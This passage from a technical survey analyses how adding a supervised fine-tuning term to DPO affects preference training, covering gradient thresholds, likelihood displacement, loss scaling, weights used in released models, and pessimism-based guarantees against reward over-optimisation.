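The threshold also moves during training, because $w$ changes. With lambda at 0.03, the upward push is 1.6 times the downward push at the start, when $w$ is 0.05. By the time the scaled margin (beta times the bracket in the DPO loss) reaches 3, $w$ has dropped to about 0.0047 and the upward push is more than seven times the downward push. The SFT term outweighs the preference term once the scaled margin passes about 0.85, and from then on most of what the model learns from the pair is imitation of the chosen response.

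Different pairs reach this point at different times. A pair whose margin grows quickly soon acts as an ordinary SFT example, but if a pair's margin falls below the reference model's, its $w$ rises above half of beta. Since $w$ can never exceed beta, with a beta of 0.1 a lambda of 0.05 would be enough throughout training for every pair whose ratio is at most 1.5. This calculation treats each pair separately, but in a real batch the updates from other pairs also change the chosen response's probability.

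The DPO loss flattens out as the margin grows, but the SFT loss keeps rewarding higher probability until the model gives the chosen response with certainty. This creates a trade-off in setting the SFT term's weight. *Rethinking DPO* explains that the term repairs DPO's weakness only if its weight is large enough, but that overfitting becomes more likely if it dominates.

### Why tuning beta is not a substitute

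On a single pair, beta changes only the size of the DPO update, not its direction. Liu and colleagues say this is why DPO's existing pull towards the reference model does not stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. The SFT term adds a multiple of $g_+$ alone, which turns the update towards the chosen response.

Once the SFT term is added, however, beta also affects the direction of the update, because lowering beta shrinks $w$ but leaves lambda unchanged. With lambda at 0.025, the upward push at the start of training is 1.5 times the downward push when beta is 0.1, and six times when beta is 0.01. A developer who lowers beta without changing lambda therefore also shifts training towards imitation, perhaps unintentionally.

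Liu and colleagues avoid this by writing the weight as a product, $\lambda = \kappa\beta$ (they write $\kappa$ as $\eta$). The ratio of the upward push to the downward one then starts at $1 + 2\kappa$, whatever beta is. In their experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models, they set $\kappa$ to 0.005 after comparing results on held-out pairs. By their formula, the upward push starts only 1% stronger than the downward one, and is about 11% stronger at a scaled margin of 3 and three times as strong at 6. A weight this small therefore makes a real difference only on pairs whose margin has grown well past the reference model's.

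### Probability that belongs to neither response

The combined loss also says something about responses outside the pair, on which the DPO loss is silent. In the three-response example of Liu and colleagues, the good response *a* beats the mediocre *b*, and the worthless *c* is in no pair. The reference model gives *a* and *b* the same probability, so the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

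A policy that splits its answers evenly between *a* and *c* brings this loss to zero. The SFT term adds $-\lambda \log \pi(a)$, which is 0.69λ for that policy. This term is zero only if *a* has probability 1, so for any positive λ the single best policy always answers *a*.

This correctly describes what the two losses permit, but it is a much weaker prediction of what training does. Suppose the model is a table with one logit per response, and training can change each logit independently. A DPO step then raises the logit of *a*, lowers that of *b* by the same amount and leaves *c* alone. The log-probability of *a* rises at a rate of $1 - \pi(a) + \pi(b)$, which is never negative, so the chosen response cannot become less likely. Once the logit of *a* has risen by 2 and that of *b* has fallen by 2, the probabilities have moved from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to 0.954, 0.017 and 0.029. Response *c*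 has lost most of its probability although it appears in no pair. Gradient descent from this reference model never reaches the bad policy in the example, with or without an SFT term.

The danger arises when responses share parameters, as in the previous section's example with two-dimensional vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes". Training with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" moved the probability to "Yes". In that example the inner product of the gradients is 3.4 times the squared length of $g_+$, so at a beta of 0.1 the threshold for lambda is 0.05 × 2.4, or 0.12. The table shows the initial rate of change of each log-probability when training moves only the hidden embedding.

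| Lambda | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.015 | −0.115 | +0.185 |
| 0.12 | 0 | −0.064 | +0.032 |
| 0.2 | +0.010 | −0.030 | −0.070 |
| 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.013 | −0.198 |

Lambda needs to be slightly higher here than the threshold at which the chosen response stops losing probability. At that threshold, "Yes", which means the opposite, still gains probability, now entirely from "Never". "Yes" starts to lose probability only when lambda exceeds about 0.145, and above 0.27 the rejected "Never" begins to gain as well. The useful range is between these two values, but a developer who tracks only the log-probability of chosen responses cannot see where it begins.

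This reasoning depends on the unseen response being bad. Suppose instead that *c* is the best of the three, with a true reward of 2 against 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. The policy that splits its answers between *a* and *c* then averages 1.5, while the policy favoured by the SFT term gets 1. The dataset is the same in both cases, a single comparison in which *a* beats *b*, so a developer can't tell from it which case holds. Adding an SFT term means trusting the responses that annotators have seen over those they haven't. Liu and colleagues prove that this caution helps under certain conditions, which the next section examines.

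Better rejected responses can remove some of this uncertainty. If the reference model in the example generated them, *c* would turn up as the rejected response in about one draw in ten. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which trains models to act in several steps by learning from expert behaviour, analyses this arrangement with an expert's action as the chosen response and a sample from the reference model as the rejected one. Let $q$ be the expert's probability distribution over actions. If the logits can move independently, the average first step of each loss changes them in the direction

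$$\text{DPO: } \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(q - \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{SFT term: } \lambda\,(q - \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The two directions are identical. *Agentic-DPO* presents this as a reason why the SFT term helps, since the two losses do not conflict. But on the first step, the term therefore only does what a higher learning rate would do. It has a separate effect only once the policy has moved away from the reference model. The SFT term then lowers the probability of whatever the current policy favours over the expert's actions, while the rejected samples still reflect what the reference model favoured.

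### Lambda as the price of a floor

There is another way to interpret lambda, which does not depend on gradients at all. A developer might want the best possible DPO loss on condition that chosen responses stay likely:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)] \ge F$$

The constant $F$ is a floor under the average log-probability of chosen responses. For the pair in the first section, a floor at the reference model's value of −12 would admit policy A, at −11, and exclude policy B, at −16. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to charge for violating it, at a price known as a Lagrange multiplier:

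$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\big(F - \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)]\big)$$

Since $\lambda F$ does not depend on the model's parameters, it does not affect training, so the remaining objective is DPO with an SFT term. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* to justify the SFT term, which they also use to stabilise their training runs. They do not test the derivation itself experimentally.

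In this reading, lambda at the optimum is the rate at which the DPO loss increases as the log-probability floor rises. If the best DPO solution already lies above the floor, lambda is zero and the SFT term isn't needed to enforce the constraint.

Wang and colleagues call the two problems equivalent, which is a little too strong. A policy that minimises the combined loss does solve the constrained problem, with the floor set at the average log-probability the policy reaches. But because a neural network's loss is not convex, there may be floors that no fixed lambda corresponds to. A developer who picks lambda also sets the floor only indirectly, and learns its value only after training.

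A true constraint would stop affecting training once the average log-probability of the chosen responses was safely above the floor, but with a fixed lambda the SFT term keeps pushing that average up. To enforce a floor, a developer could raise lambda whenever the average falls below it and lower lambda when the average recovers. Even then, the floor would apply only to the average, so some chosen responses could become very unlikely if others became likely enough to offset them.

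The floor also has no connection to the reference model. Minimising the SFT loss on chosen responses is the same as minimising a KL divergence from the distribution of those responses to the policy, so the SFT term pulls the policy towards the data. *Rethinking DPO* points out that this tends to move the policy away from the reference model, which works against the original purpose of beta. The pull towards the data and the pull towards the reference model nearly coincide if the reference model wrote the chosen responses, but they conflict if a stronger model or a person with a different style wrote them.

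### Whole responses or single tokens

The effect of a given lambda depends on whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged over the tokens of the response. The first section defines the loss as a sum, but many implementations use the average. For a response of 300 tokens, the sum and its gradient are 300 times as large as the average and its gradient, so a weight of 0.2 on the average has the same effect as a weight of 0.00067 on the sum. The threshold of 0.025 from the example above becomes 7.5 if the loss is an average.

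DPO uses sums, so in the per-token version the two parts of the combined loss are on different scales. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which several later recipes cite for the SFT term, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) divide that term by the total length of the response. They tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and settled on 1, with beta at 0.1. For a 300-token response, this is equivalent to a lambda of 0.0033 on the sum, or about 7% of $w$ at the start of training. With the ratio of 1.5 used above and a lambda this small, the chosen response would keep becoming less likely until the scaled margin reached 2.6. Yet the chosen responses in their runs became more likely, which suggests that the ratio in their data was closer to 1 and that the imbalance needed only a small correction.

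Dividing the SFT loss by length gives every chosen response equal weight, whereas summing it gives every token equal weight. With division, a token in a 1,000-token solution therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token one. Long solutions also have the most shared tokens whose probability DPO can push down.

A published formula does not always show whether the code summed the SFT loss over tokens or averaged it. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan and colleagues write the loss as a sum, but they almost certainly used the average. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2. They stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at 0.693, so their unweighted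 SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too small for the sum over a chat response of ordinary length.

They set the upper limit so that the SFT term would regularise training and not dominate it. Equal loss values are a poor test of that, because training follows gradients. For a 300-token response, a weight of 0.5 on the average equals 0.0017 on the sum. The DPO weight $w$ starts at 0.05 if beta is 0.1, and at 0.005 if beta is 0.01 (they considered both values for DPO). At a weight of 0.5, where the two losses looked equal, the SFT term's gradient on the chosen response was therefore initially 3% or 33% as strong as DPO's. At their best weight of 0.03, it was 0.2% or 2% as strong. Comparing lambda with $w$ in the same unit is a better way to tell which term dominates.

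### Weights in released models

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (NVIDIA, 2024) describes DPO runs in which chosen and rejected responses both became steadily less likely, even when the chosen ones were of high quality. Long training also tended to improve one benchmark while making others worse. NVIDIA added an SFT term to counter both problems, partly because the reference model had not generated the preference data, and tried weights between 0.00001 and 0.001.

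These weights are much smaller than the others in this section, but beta was also very small, between 0.0003 and 0.003. The report doesn't specify whether the SFT loss was a sum. If it was, lambda could have been anywhere from less than 1% of the starting $w$ to nearly seven times that value. The stage-by-stage results include DPO only with the SFT term, so they don't show how much the term contributed.

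NVIDIA also took care over what the SFT term would teach. Where no correct answer was available for checking, a reward model selected pairs whose chosen response was good in its own right, and 160,000 pairs remained. A later stage used a different preference loss, which takes into account how much better the chosen response is. For that stage NVIDIA filtered less strictly, kept 300,000 pairs and fixed the SFT weight at 0.00001. A lower weight fits looser filtering, since the model then copies less from mediocre chosen responses. (The report calls this later method RPO, for reward-aware preference optimization. Liu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for DPO with an SFT term, and Pang and colleagues call theirs Iterative RPO.)

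For Llama 3, Meta gave the SFT term a weight of 0.2 and set beta to 0.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the term as a way to preserve the desired format of answers and prevent the log-probability of chosen responses from falling. Meta likens it to the term in Pang and colleagues, which would make it a per-token average, but does not specify whether it is an average or a sum. Responses in Meta's preference data averaged 284 tokens, so an average would make the upward push on the chosen response about 1.4% stronger than the downward push on the rejected one at the start of training, while a sum would make it five times as strong.

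When training Llama 3 with DPO, Meta added the SFT term and also masked the model's special tokens, which means leaving them out of the loss. These tokens mark who is speaking and where a message ends, and they occur in both responses of every pair. With them in the loss, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesised that DPO was pushing the probability of these tokens up and down at once. The SFT term counteracts the same conflict on all the ordinary words that the two responses share, which the mask doesn't cover. If the mask applied only to the DPO part of the loss, the SFT term was the only part in this stage that trained the model when to stop.

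Newer reports still use the recipe. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) adopts it almost unchanged, with a weight of 0.2, a beta of 0.1 and masked termination tokens, and gives the same reason for the masking. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) applies it to a model built from Llama 3.1 8B that evaluates other models' answers. Each response is a written critique followed by a judgement. The developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. They applied the SFT loss only to chosen responses, to avoid making poor critiques more likely.

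Neither report is evidence that 0.2 or 1 is a good weight for another model. TeleChat2's developers reused Meta's values for both lambda and beta, and Atla tried only two weights. Two reports are also too few to show whether developers in general are keeping the term or dropping it. Anyone copying a published weight needs to know at least the beta, the typical response length and whether the code sums or averages the loss. Most of these reports leave out the last detail.

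## The theory of the SFT term as caution about uncertain rewards

Many reward functions fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and they can disagree widely about responses that appear in few pairs or none. A policy that maximises one of these functions will favour high-scoring responses, including those whose scores are high only by mistake. Researchers call the resulting loss of true quality over-optimisation. DPO is as prone to it as RLHF, since DPO also fits a reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to the pairs.

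Pessimism is a standard way to handle uncertain rewards in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy is learned from a fixed dataset. It means judging each policy by the least favourable reward that still fits the data. Liu and colleagues apply this principle to preference pairs and derive DPO with an SFT term.

### From pessimism to the SFT term

Their starting point is a search for the policy with the best worst case:

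$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big\{ \kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of a candidate, averaged over the pairs. A candidate can lower the policy's score by giving its responses low rewards, but if it contradicts the comparisons, $\mathcal{L}(r)$ rises and the candidate is no longer the minimiser. The weight $\kappa$, the same as in the previous section, sets how cautious the search is. The objective measures rewards relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons give information only about differences in reward.

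Suppose a prompt has a usual answer, which the baseline always gives, and an unusual one. All candidates assign the usual answer a reward of 2. An optimistic candidate assigns the unusual answer 4, and a pessimistic one assigns it 0. The two answers score as follows with $\kappa$ at 0.1 and no KL penalty.

| | Loss of optimistic candidate | Loss of gloomy candidate | Worst case, usual answer | Worst case, unusual answer |
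|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few comparisons | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| More comparisons | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

When both candidates fit equally well, the best policy sticks to the usual answer. It switches to the unusual one once further comparisons fit the pessimistic candidate less well. With the same evidence but $\kappa$ raised to 0.3, it would give the unusual answer only about 42% of the time.

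Nobody can run this search directly on a language model, because each candidate policy would need its own search for the worst reward. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the order, choosing the reward first and then the best policy for that reward. The swap is valid only under a condition discussed below. Its advantage is that the inner problem is now the RLHF objective for a known reward, whose solution $\pi_r$ has the closed form $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)/Z$. This policy achieves a penalised reward of $\beta \log Z(x)$ on prompt $x$, which leaves

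$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big\{ \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y)\big] + \mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}$$

The last step is the substitution that produces DPO, $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The normalising factor cancels inside the expectation as well as in the Bradley-Terry loss. The reference model's own log-probabilities do not depend on the parameters, so training can ignore them where they stand alone. The result is

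$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \kappa\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is DPO plus an SFT loss on responses from the baseline policy, with lambda equal to $\kappa\beta$. Liu and colleagues call it regularized preference optimization (RPO), and in practice they use the chosen responses as the baseline.

The link between imitation and pessimism is clearest in the quantity $\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y)$, which measures how much better than the baseline a policy could do if the candidate reward were true. If a candidate assigns a very high reward to some response outside the data, its best policy moves probability to that response and away from the baseline's responses, so the policy's SFT loss is high. Penalising low probability on the baseline's responses therefore penalises rewards that imply large gains, and such a reward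 is favoured only if the preference pairs support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected true reward, $\hat\pi$ the policy that solves the cautious objective and $\pi$ any policy to compare it with. The theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and that the true reward is among the candidates. With a chance of at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ pairs,

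$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\sqrt{\log(M/\delta)} + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

$M$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate closely, and the coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ measures how well the pairs cover $\pi$. The bound on the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

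The preference pairs need to cover only the comparison policy $\pi$, for the same reason as in other pessimistic methods. Since the true reward is one of the candidates, the worst-case value of $\hat\pi$ cannot exceed its true value by more than sampling error. $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case of all policies, so its worst case is at least as good as that of $\pi$. If the pairs cover $\pi$ well, no candidate that fits them can rate $\pi$ far below its true value. Errors that overrate strange responses therefore do not affect the guarantee. The guarantees for a method that simply maximises the best-fitting reward, by contrast, require the data to cover every policy it might choose.

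To define the coefficient, let $e_r = r^* - r$ be the error of candidate $r$ relative to the true reward $r^*$. Then

$$C_\pi = \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e_r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(e_r(x,y_1) - e_r(x,y_2))^2\big]}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The denominator is the size of the errors that the pairs can reveal, and the numerator is the error that matters for judging $\pi$. Suppose the candidates disagree about one response only, which occurs in 1% of pairs and never in the baseline. For a policy that always gives this response, the coefficient can reach $1/\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10. At one pair in 10,000 it can reach 100, and if the response occurs in no pair it is infinite and the theorem has no content. The bound contains the square of the coefficient because a single $\kappa$ has to serve for every comparison policy.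 If a developer knew $C_\pi$ for one policy of interest and divided $\kappa$ by it, the factor $C_\pi^2+1$ would become $2C_\pi$.

The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 14 for rewards between 0 and 1, but about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5. It grows this way because the sigmoid flattens at its ends. An annotator who follows Bradley-Terry picks the better response 99.3% of the time at a reward difference of 5 and 99.8% of the time at 6, so telling these differences apart takes very many comparisons. The proof's bound is somewhat loose, and using the exact minimum slope of the sigmoid would reduce the factor at $R=5$ to about 150. But the factor would still grow exponentially with $R$, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

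The bound is numerically useless for a large network. In the most favourable case, with $R=1$, a comparison policy equal to the baseline (so that $C_\pi$ is zero) and no KL term, the gap can never exceed 1, and the bound drops below 1 only when $N$ is more than about $72\log(M/\delta)$. Standard estimates of $\log M$ for a network grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a network with 7 billion parameters would need about 500 billion pairs. UltraFeedback has 64,000. The theorem can still offer the qualitative lesson that caution removes the need to cover every policy.

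A corollary extends the guarantee to new prompts. It multiplies the bound on the gap to the best policy by the largest ratio of a prompt's probability in the new distribution to its probability in training. To support the assumption that this ratio is bounded, Liu and colleagues plot embeddings of their training prompts and the prompts in two chat benchmarks, reduced from 1,536 dimensions to two, and show that they overlap. This is weak support, since prompts that are close in two dimensions can be far apart in the others, and a single type of prompt that appears in the new distribution but not in training makes the ratio infinite.

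### Which responses to imitate, and how strongly

The theorem requires the pairs to cover the baseline policy, but the baseline need not be good. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline, and the definition of the coefficient gives some support for that choice. If the comparison policy is the baseline itself, the coefficient's numerator is zero for every candidate. The theorem's constant is therefore smallest when the learned policy is compared with the baseline, so with the chosen responses as the baseline, the theorem guarantees a policy nearly as good as their source.

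By this standard, however, imitating the rejected responses would be almost as good. Both responses of each pair are in the data, so any average difference in error between chosen and rejected responses also shows up in the pairs. Exchanging one baseline for the other therefore changes $C_\pi$ by at most 1 for any comparison policy, assuming that the prompts come from the same distribution. When the comparison policy is the source of the chosen responses, the factor $C_\pi^2+1$ is 1 with chosen responses as the baseline and at most 2 with rejected ones, and the rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ stays the same. Yet no practitioner would add an SFT loss on rejected responses and expect the model to do about as well. Most of the case for imitating chosen responses must therefore rest on arguments other than the theorem, such as the effect on each update.

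The theorem can be this indifferent because its SFT term fades away. It sets

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{(1+e^R)^2}\sqrt{\frac{24\log(M/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

so lambda, the product of the two, shrinks as $1/N$. A hundred times more pairs means a lambda a hundred times smaller. Part of that decrease only keeps pace with beta, which also scales the DPO update, so relative to DPO the term becomes ten times weaker. With enough data even a poor baseline does little harm.

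In practice developers keep the weight fixed. An intermediate step of the proof shows what a fixed weight does to the guarantee. For any $\kappa$ and $\beta$, the gap is at most

$$\frac{(1+e^R)^4\,C_\pi^2}{8}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{3\log(M/\delta)}{\kappa N} \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The middle term comes from too little caution and falls as data accumulate. The first comes from too much caution, and with a fixed $\kappa$ more data does not reduce it. At $\kappa = 0.005$, the value in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the first term equals 0.12 times $C_\pi^2$, so it exceeds the whole range of rewards once $C_\pi$ reaches 3. The theorem then no longer guarantees improvement, though a fixed weight is not necessarily harmful.

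Nor does the theorem explain the value 0.005. With 60,000 pairs, $R=1$ and 95% confidence, the formula for $\kappa$ gives 0.005 if about 7,700 reward functions suffice to approximate all the candidates. A language model can represent vastly more. (An appendix table in the same work lists "eta", their symbol for $\kappa$, as 0.01 and 0.05. These are probably values of beta under the wrong label.)

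### Exact solutions and training runs

This theory concerns the exact solution of the objective. The policy in the theorem may be any distribution over the responses that the reference model can produce, and the proof doesn't describe how to reach the solution. A real training run starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of gradient steps, often in a single pass over the data.

The pessimistic argument rules out the bad policy in the earlier three-response example, but gradient descent would not have reached that policy anyway. The theory also does not model gradients, so it cannot explain displacement caused by overlapping gradients. Liu and colleagues observe that chosen responses stay more likely with the SFT term than with plain DPO, and they interpret this as a sign of reduced over-optimisation. The observation also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the SFT term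 directly raises the log-probability of the chosen responses. Supporting the pessimistic account specifically would require showing that the term helps more where the preference pairs leave the reward uncertain.

### When the swap fails

The order of the search can be swapped if the objective is concave in the policy and convex in the reward. It is concave in the policy because expected reward is linear in the policy and the KL penalty, which is subtracted, is convex. As a function of the reward, it is the sum of a linear part and a convex loss, so the convexity condition holds if every weighted average of two candidate rewards is also a candidate. Liu and colleagues require a slightly weaker property, that for any two candidates and any weighting there is a third candidate whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs under every policy.

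A small example shows why the candidate rewards should include averages. Suppose a prompt has one safe response, worth 0.5 for certain, and two rare ones. One candidate reward gives the first rare response 1 and the second 0, the other reverses these values, and the data fit both candidates equally well. If the policy is chosen before the reward, it should give the safe response, because either rare response might be worth 0. If the reward is chosen first, the best policy gives whichever rare response that reward values at 1. Adding the average of the two candidates removes this mismatch. Under the average, all three responses are worth 0.5, so no policy can do better than the safe one, and the search for the least favourable reward selects the average.

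Huang and colleagues base their objection on an example of this kind. The reference model gives the safe response with probability 0.5, each of the two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a fourth, worthless response the rest of the time, where $n$ is the number of pairs. With ten pairs, about 12% of datasets contain neither rare response. In those datasets, both candidates fit the pairs equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. The following table shows the resulting policies, calculated for $n=10$ and a beta of 0.1, with their alternative method, χPO, in the last row.

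| Policy | Safe | Rare, truly worth 1 | Rare, truly worth 0 | Fourth | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO, with or without SFT term | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

The SFT term makes no difference, whatever its weight. Only two policies are available, one for each candidate reward. The safe response has the same probability under both, and so does the fourth response. Huang and colleagues compute the term on the reference model's responses, but an SFT loss on chosen responses would also be the same for both policies, because the only chosen responses in such a dataset are the safe one and the fourth.

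In this example, DPO also causes likelihood displacement, and gradients are not the cause. The exact DPO solution cuts the safe response's probability from 0.50 to 0.06, even though that response is in the data and usually wins its comparisons with the fourth response. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the restricted set of rewards. The model has to assign rewards to responses that were never compared in its training data, and it is confidently wrong about one of them.

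A higher beta helps. At 0.5, the worthless rare response gets only 17% probability and the expected reward is 0.33. The full proof rules out this fix by adding a second prompt on which the useful response is only slightly better than the others, so a model with a high beta stays too close to the reference to exploit the difference. The resulting proposition holds with a probability of at least 6%, for any number of pairs $n \ge 2$ and any SFT weight. The policy trained with DPO and the SFT term falls short of a well-covered policy by at least 1/16 if beta is below $1/(2\log n)$, and by at least a constant divided by $\log n$ if beta is above that value. Halving a gap of the second kind requires squaring the number of pairs.

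The proof assumes that ties break in the worst way, but this is not essential, since the wrong candidate would still win half the time with a coin flip. A more serious limit is that the model in the proof can represent only two policies. Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO with an SFT term is insufficient to mitigate over-optimisation, and they call the convexity it needs unrealistic for language models. They have shown that no general guarantee exists without some such condition, but not whether language models actually fail in this way.

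Averaging two rewards corresponds to taking the geometric mean of their best policies and rescaling it to sum to one. The condition therefore requires that a model that can represent two policies can also represent this compromise between them. A table with one logit per response can do this by averaging the logits. A network of fixed size is not guaranteed to, since averaging its parameters does not average its outputs, but a large one might come close. Liu and colleagues list linear rewards and the set of all Lipschitz-continuous rewards (those that change at a limited rate) as cases that satisfy the condition, but neither case describes a particular network.

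### A stronger penalty for leaving the reference model

χPO avoids the problem by changing the penalty instead of adding an SFT term. The idea starts from the question of how far an error in the learned reward can grow when the policy moves away from the reference model. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote both responses of every pair, so the learned reward is accurate on average over its responses. For another policy $\pi$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

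$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e_r| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e_r|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e_r^2]}$$

The expectation of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi$ is another coverage coefficient. Up to constants, it equals the chi-squared divergence between the policies, so penalising this divergence directly penalises uncertainty.

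KL divergence grows far too slowly to serve the same purpose. For a policy that always gives one response, the coverage coefficient is one over the reference model's probability of that response, and the KL divergence is the logarithm of that number. A response that the reference model gives one time in 20 has a coefficient of 20 and a KL divergence of 3.0, while one that it gives one time in a million has a coefficient of a million and a KL divergence of 13.8. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this factor to roughly 11, up to a constant.

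To turn this into a loss on pairs, Huang and colleagues repeat the DPO derivation with the sum of both divergences as the penalty. The KL part remains because the chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the rearrangement for the reward breaks down. The only change to the DPO loss, apart from clipping the difference between the two responses to a fixed range, is that the probability ratio joins its logarithm:

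$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

When a response becomes much more likely than it was under the reference model, the ratio dominates, so a modest further increase in probability accounts for a large reward. This is why χPO gives the worthless rare response in the table a probability of only 0.26.

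The guarantee for χPO has the same form as that of Liu and colleagues. If beta suits the comparison policy, the gap shrinks as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is that policy's coverage coefficient. The set of policies need not be convex, but it must contain the best policy under the new penalty, and the implied rewards must be bounded. The exponential factor in the reward range remains, and the result again concerns exact solutions. It also covers a narrower kind of data. Liu and colleagues allow pairs from any source that covers the comparison policy, which matters because many preference datasets contain responses from other models.

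### The same term with the opposite sign

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach the SFT term by a shorter route. They begin with fitting the reward and add a penalty on the value of the best policy under it:

$$\min_r\; \mathcal{L}(r) + \alpha\,J^*(r), \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi\,\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}$$

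Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, this favours the one that gives the lowest expected reward.

There is an obstacle. Adding the same amount to all rewards leaves the comparisons unchanged but raises $J^*$, so the penalty could be met by lowering every reward. Cen and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. With that condition,

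$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

and the penalty becomes an SFT loss on the calibration policy's responses with weight $\alpha\beta$. The calibration policy does the work of Liu and colleagues' baseline, and Cen and colleagues describe the two algorithms, developed around the same time, as differing in this choice. Their derivation has the reward chosen first from the outset, so it needs no swap to reach the loss. Their guarantees are for rewards that are linear in known features. As Huang and colleagues point out, linearity supplies the required convexity, so these guarantees do not answer the objection about networks.

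This version also explains when the term should be negative. An over-optimistic reward is useful if the developer can collect new comparisons during training, because the policy produces the responses that the reward overrates, annotators compare them, and the next fit corrects the mistake. Cen and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of the penalty in this online setting, which pushes the policy away from the calibration policy. Huang and colleagues cite a result by Tengyang Xie and others that DPO with a reversed SFT term has strong guarantees online without any convexity condition, and they find the contrast with the offline case surprising.

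Llama 3 falls between the two settings. Meta collected fresh comparisons over six rounds, but its SFT term had the ordinary, cautious sign. On this theory, the term makes each round's model safer to use, but the next round's comparisons provide less information about responses the model has not yet tried.

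## Other losses that keep preferred responses likely

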